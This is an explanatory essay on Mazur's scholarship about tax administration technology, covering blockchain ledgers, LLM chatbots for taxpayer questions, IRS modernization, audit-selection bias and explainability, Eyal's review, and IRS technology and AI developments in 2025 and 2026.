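A blockchain is a ledger that several parties keep copies of. Each new batch of entries includes a short code computed from the batch before it, so altering an old entry breaks the codes that follow, and the other parties can tell. In "Can Blockchain Revolutionize Tax Administration?" (2022), Mazur proposed one blockchain for information returns and another for digital invoices.

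Information returns are the forms on which employers, banks and other payers report what they paid. If a company pays a freelance designer $8,000 in March 2026, it reports the payment early in 2027, and the IRS compares that form with the designer's tax return some months later. With a shared ledger, the company could record the payment in March and the IRS would see it at once. The invoice ledger would do the same for sales between businesses. If a builder deducted $20,000 for a supplier's invoice, the IRS could check whether the supplier had recorded the same amount as income.

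Mazur wanted to narrow the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, and to make the system cheaper to run. But she concluded that a blockchain would achieve little unless the government also made other changes. She had given Tax Notes two examples in 2020, standardizing the format of the data and sometimes simplifying the law. A ride-hailing company can report that it paid a driver $40,000, but it doesn't know what the driver spent on fuel and repairs. If the driver deducts $15,000 in costs, getting the company's report sooner doesn't help the IRS check that deduction. Mazur suggested a standard deduction for businesses like the driver's, which would make the driver's actual costs irrelevant.

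A ledger also can't correct an entry that was false from the start or reveal cash payments that nobody records. And the ledger may not need to be a blockchain. *Blockchain Initiatives for Tax Administration*, a parallel article in the *UCLA Law Review*, considers a private blockchain that only approved members could use. That would help with privacy, but blockchains are most useful to people who don't trust any single party to keep the records, and the IRS already keeps everyone's tax records. Since 2019, Italy has routed most invoices between businesses through a central government system that doesn't use a blockchain. Most of the benefit Mazur describes comes from getting standardized data early, which an ordinary database could also provide.

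### Answering taxpayers' questions

In "Beyond ChatGPT" (2024), Mazur and Thimmesch argued that discussions of LLMs had neglected the public sector, using tax agencies as their case study. They distinguished tools for serving the public, such as chatbots, from tools for an agency's internal work, such as staff training. They also wanted agencies to build tools for communities that now get worse service.

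The article's subtitle refers to "augmented" LLMs. Augmenting a model usually means connecting it to other software or to a chosen set of documents, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what it absorbed in training. Suppose a taxpayer asks whether she can claim her mother, who lives in her own apartment, as a dependent:

1. The software searches an approved collection, such as the current IRS publications, for passages about parents and dependents.
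2. It gives the model those passages along with the question and tells it to answer from them.
3. The model drafts a reply. A parent may live elsewhere, but the daughter must pay more than half of her mother's support, and the mother's gross income must be under a limit ($5,200 for 2025).
4. The software shows the reply with a link to the publication, or passes the case to an employee if the passages don't settle it.

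The search may turn up an old publication with last year's limit, or the model may leave the limit out. If the mother has a taxable pension of $12,000, either error will lead the daughter to claim a $500 credit she isn't entitled to, and she usually can't keep it just because the answer came from the IRS. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which is about agencies in general, warns that LLMs tend to sound confident whether or not they are right. It says that retrieving documents may make them more accurate, but that errors may persist.

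*Transforming Tax Communications With Large Language Models* (Mazur and Thimmesch, 2024) emphasizes human oversight and collaboration with the people affected as safeguards. Oversight is hard to arrange for a chatbot because the agency saves little time if an employee has to approve every reply. In practice, the employee would have to test the system beforehand and check a sample of its conversations.

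In a privacy assessment, the IRS described a project to find out whether an LLM with retrieval could bring together several designated IRS sources. Its public chatbots have been simpler. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, said they gave only predetermined answers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Do Not Solely Rely on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate*.

In 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration warned that unreliable answers from the IRS's chatbots could lead people to make mistakes on their returns. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the IRS's performance data were too poor to show whether the chatbots worked. The auditors also reviewed 40 employees who answered live chats and found 60 percent handling several conversations at once, according to The Trusted Professional's *IRS Chatbots Under Scrutiny After Audit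 Finds Accuracy and Oversight Concerns*. If the chatbots were still scripted, the audit is weak evidence about how accurate an LLM would be. It is better evidence about oversight, because an agency that can't measure its scripted answers will find it harder to check answers that a model writes afresh each time.

### Modernization first, AI second

In "Modernizing the IRS in the Age of AI", published in the *Virginia Tax Review* in 2025, Mazur argued that the IRS can't responsibly adopt AI until it fixes its data, its management and its legal oversight. In her abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Tax Review Publishes New Issue*, she summarizes this approach as "modernization first, AI second".

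Mazur doesn't deny that AI could help the IRS, which handles more than 260 million returns a year. It could summarize documents for auditors, draft routine notices and find suspicious patterns. Her objection, as Mirit Eyal of the University of Alabama explains in her review, starts with the agency's computers. The IRS still depends on the Individual Master File, a system of taxpayer accounts designed in the 1960s that doesn't connect well with modern software. Other records sit in separate databases in incompatible formats. Staff typed some of them in, and scanning software read others from paper. If a taxpayer's return is in one system and the correction is in another, a model with access only to the first will treat an error the taxpayer has already fixed as a new one.

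Mazur also draws evidence from the automation the IRS already has. The Automated Underreporter Program compares tax returns with information returns and produces huge numbers of mismatches that turn out not to be violations. For example, a client might report $8,000 paid to a consultant as "other income" while the consultant correctly includes it in her business receipts. The program finds a mismatch because the $8,000 isn't on the line it checks, though she has paid all the tax she owes. The IRS also used incomplete data to build its models for choosing which large partnerships to audit, which distorted the models' estimates of risk.

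Even a fairly accurate program can flag more correct tax returns than incorrect ones, because most returns are correct. Suppose 50,000 of a million returns contain an error, and a program catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the correct ones. It flags 45,000 returns with errors and 95,000 without, so about two-thirds of the people who get a letter about a flagged return did nothing wrong.

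According to Eyal, Mazur sees no reason to assume that complex systems will be more reliable than simple ones that already fail this often. But a better model could learn to look for the consultant's $8,000 among her business receipts, which a fixed rule can't do. Mazur's argument is stronger when the data is at fault, because a model can't find a correction in a database it can't access.

### Who gets audited

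The IRS audits low-income and Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. Mazur connects this to the agency's preference for cases where it expects to find an error and can settle the matter cheaply. Many of these cases involve the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-wage workers that depends on their earnings and family. Most of the tax gap, however, comes from wealthy business owners and from businesses such as partnerships, whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns.

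A model trained on past audits can learn this pattern without any information about race. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 taxpayers, 100 file incorrect returns. The IRS audits 500 people in the first group and finds 50 incorrect returns, then audits 50 people in the second and finds 5. A model that treats every unaudited return as correct will estimate that the first group files ten times as many incorrect returns, and will recommend auditing it even more.

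A competent analyst can avoid that mistake by comparing only the audited returns, which have an error rate of 10 percent in both groups. The IRS's audits of a small random sample of taxpayers also help. The goal the agency sets for the model is a harder problem. If the goal is to correct the most returns per hour of staff time, an accurate model will still select the low-wage worker over the partnership, because one letter may settle her case while the partnership's takes years. Selecting returns by the amount of unpaid tax would shift audits toward the partnership. Mazur therefore has good reason to blame the agency's choices as well as the algorithm, but because the agency can choose differently, biased audits aren't an inevitable result of using AI.

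### A flag nobody can explain

Suppose the IRS tells a baker that she failed to report $30,000 of income. If it explains that her bank deposits exceeded her reported sales by that amount, she can show that the extra money was a loan from her sister. If it can only tell her that a model gave her return a high risk score, she doesn't know what to disprove, even though in court the taxpayer usually has to prove the IRS wrong.

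Taxpayers have a statutory right to the reasons for the IRS's decisions, and Mazur argues that those reasons are hard to give when nobody can interpret the system behind them. The IRS has to describe the basis for any additional tax it claims, but courts seldom ask why it picked a return for audit. An unexplained score is therefore a clear legal problem if the IRS relies on it to claim the $30,000. If the score only prompts an employee to examine the baker's bank records, the employee can give the reasons for any additional tax, and current law offers the baker little protection against the score itself.

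Even then, the employee may trust the score too much. Robert Kovacev warned in *Drop the Presumption of Correctness for Flawed IRS Algorithms* that IRS agents and judges may defer to an algorithm even after being told not to rely on it. He wants courts to stop presuming that the IRS is right when its claim rests on a flawed algorithm.

### Her reforms and Eyal's review

Mazur proposes four reforms. Congress should fund modernization for many years at a time, because past projects collapsed when money or political priorities changed. The IRS should hire people who can evaluate and audit AI models. It should also follow a plan to retire its old systems, so new tools don't have to run on top of them. Finally, one body should oversee AI across the agency, whose divisions have tended to work separately.

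This is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm of the 2024 articles, though the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can explain the rules on dependents using only up-to-date publications, but to tell a taxpayer why her refund is late, it needs her account and therefore depends on the Master File. Mazur's strict order, with modernization first, is also debatable because AI can help with that modernization by translating old code and reading paper forms.

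Eyal calls the article a "reality check" and its contribution "definitive". She particularly values that Mazur asks whether the IRS is ready for AI instead of whether AI could help the IRS. But she sees three gaps in the article.

Eyal wanted more on specific transparency tools, such as "model cards" (short documents that record what data a model uses and how it weighs them) and written assessments of a system's likely effects. She suggests requiring fuller explanations when a model influences an audit or a penalty than when it does something minor. Mazur's call for transparent and accountable data practices is similar but much more general.

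The second gap is practical. Mazur's plan for retiring old systems sets the order of the work, but Eyal wanted more about managing the risks during the changeover. The IRS must keep operating while it replaces its computers, so it would have to run old and new systems side by side through at least one filing season, and an error could delay millions of refunds.

Eyal's last criticism is about administrative law, the rules on how agencies must make decisions. Mazur raises the right to reasons, but Eyal asked for more on how an agency that combines human and AI judgment can still give people proper notice and a real chance to respond. This is probably the most important of the three criticisms, since much depends on whether a score counts as a reason for a decision or only as a prompt to look for one.

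### What the IRS did in 2025 and 2026

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years, which is close to the kind of funding Mazur recommends. Congress has since taken back more than half, leaving $37.6 billion, according to Thomson Reuters' *Amid Budget Cuts, AI Could Play Role in IRS Modernization*. For 2026, the agency's annual budget fell by 9 percent and the part for technology and operations by 23 percent, according to Tax Notes Talk's *Upgrading the IRS Through Tech and Automation*. So a long-term grant doesn't meet her first condition if a later Congress can cancel it.

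The IRS also lost more than 26,000 employees in a year, about a quarter of its staff, according to RealClearMarkets' *Auditing the IRS* (2026). The total doesn't show how many of them could have supervised an AI system, but the Tax Policy Center's *Cuts, Compliance, and Confidence* noted that key leaders were among those who left early.

In March 2025 the Treasury paused the IRS's modernization program. The pause affected projects to scan paper and connect data, and the IRS receives about 50 million paper returns a year, according to Tax Policy Center's *IRS Modernization Requires Fundamental Digital Transformation*. The IRS began a new technology plan that April. Michael Faulkender, a former acting commissioner, later said the overhaul would be complete by 2028, though he joked that "for 35 years, the IRS was five years away" from finishing, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS IT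 overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*. There is reason to doubt the new date, because in August 2025 National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* cited findings by Congress's auditors that the IRS had no plan for retiring one of its critical old systems.

The record on oversight is more mixed. The IRS adopted a policy on generative AI, and its internal manual has instructions for keeping an inventory of AI uses. The IRS once published 68 of those uses but has stopped, according to TXCPA's *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026). TXCPA, the Texas accountants' group, accepts some secrecy for law enforcement but objects to it as a general rule. Without a public list, outsiders can't tell which decisions a model affects, let alone ask for the model cards Eyal has in mind.

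Meanwhile, the IRS went ahead with AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks. It introduced Salesforce's Agentforce in its legal office, the Taxpayer Advocate's office and Appeals, which hears disputes over audits. According to Roetzel & Andress' *IRS to Implement New AI Programs in Review Processes*, the agents help review documents and data that taxpayers supply, while people still make the final decisions.

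That limit deals with part of Mazur's concern, but the people making the decisions may rely on the agent's summary. If the baker sends Appeals 400 pages of records and the summary omits her sister's loan, the officer has no reason to look for it. In a June 2026 article on Mondaq, a law firm questioned whether the IRS still has enough staff to review its AI systems' conclusions, and whether those who remain will be willing to challenge them. *Advisory Group Calls For IRS Modernization, Funding* (McLoone, 2026) reported that an advisory committee urged the IRS that month to modernize and adopt some AI. The committee also stressed that the work needs funding, which Mazur would want in place first.
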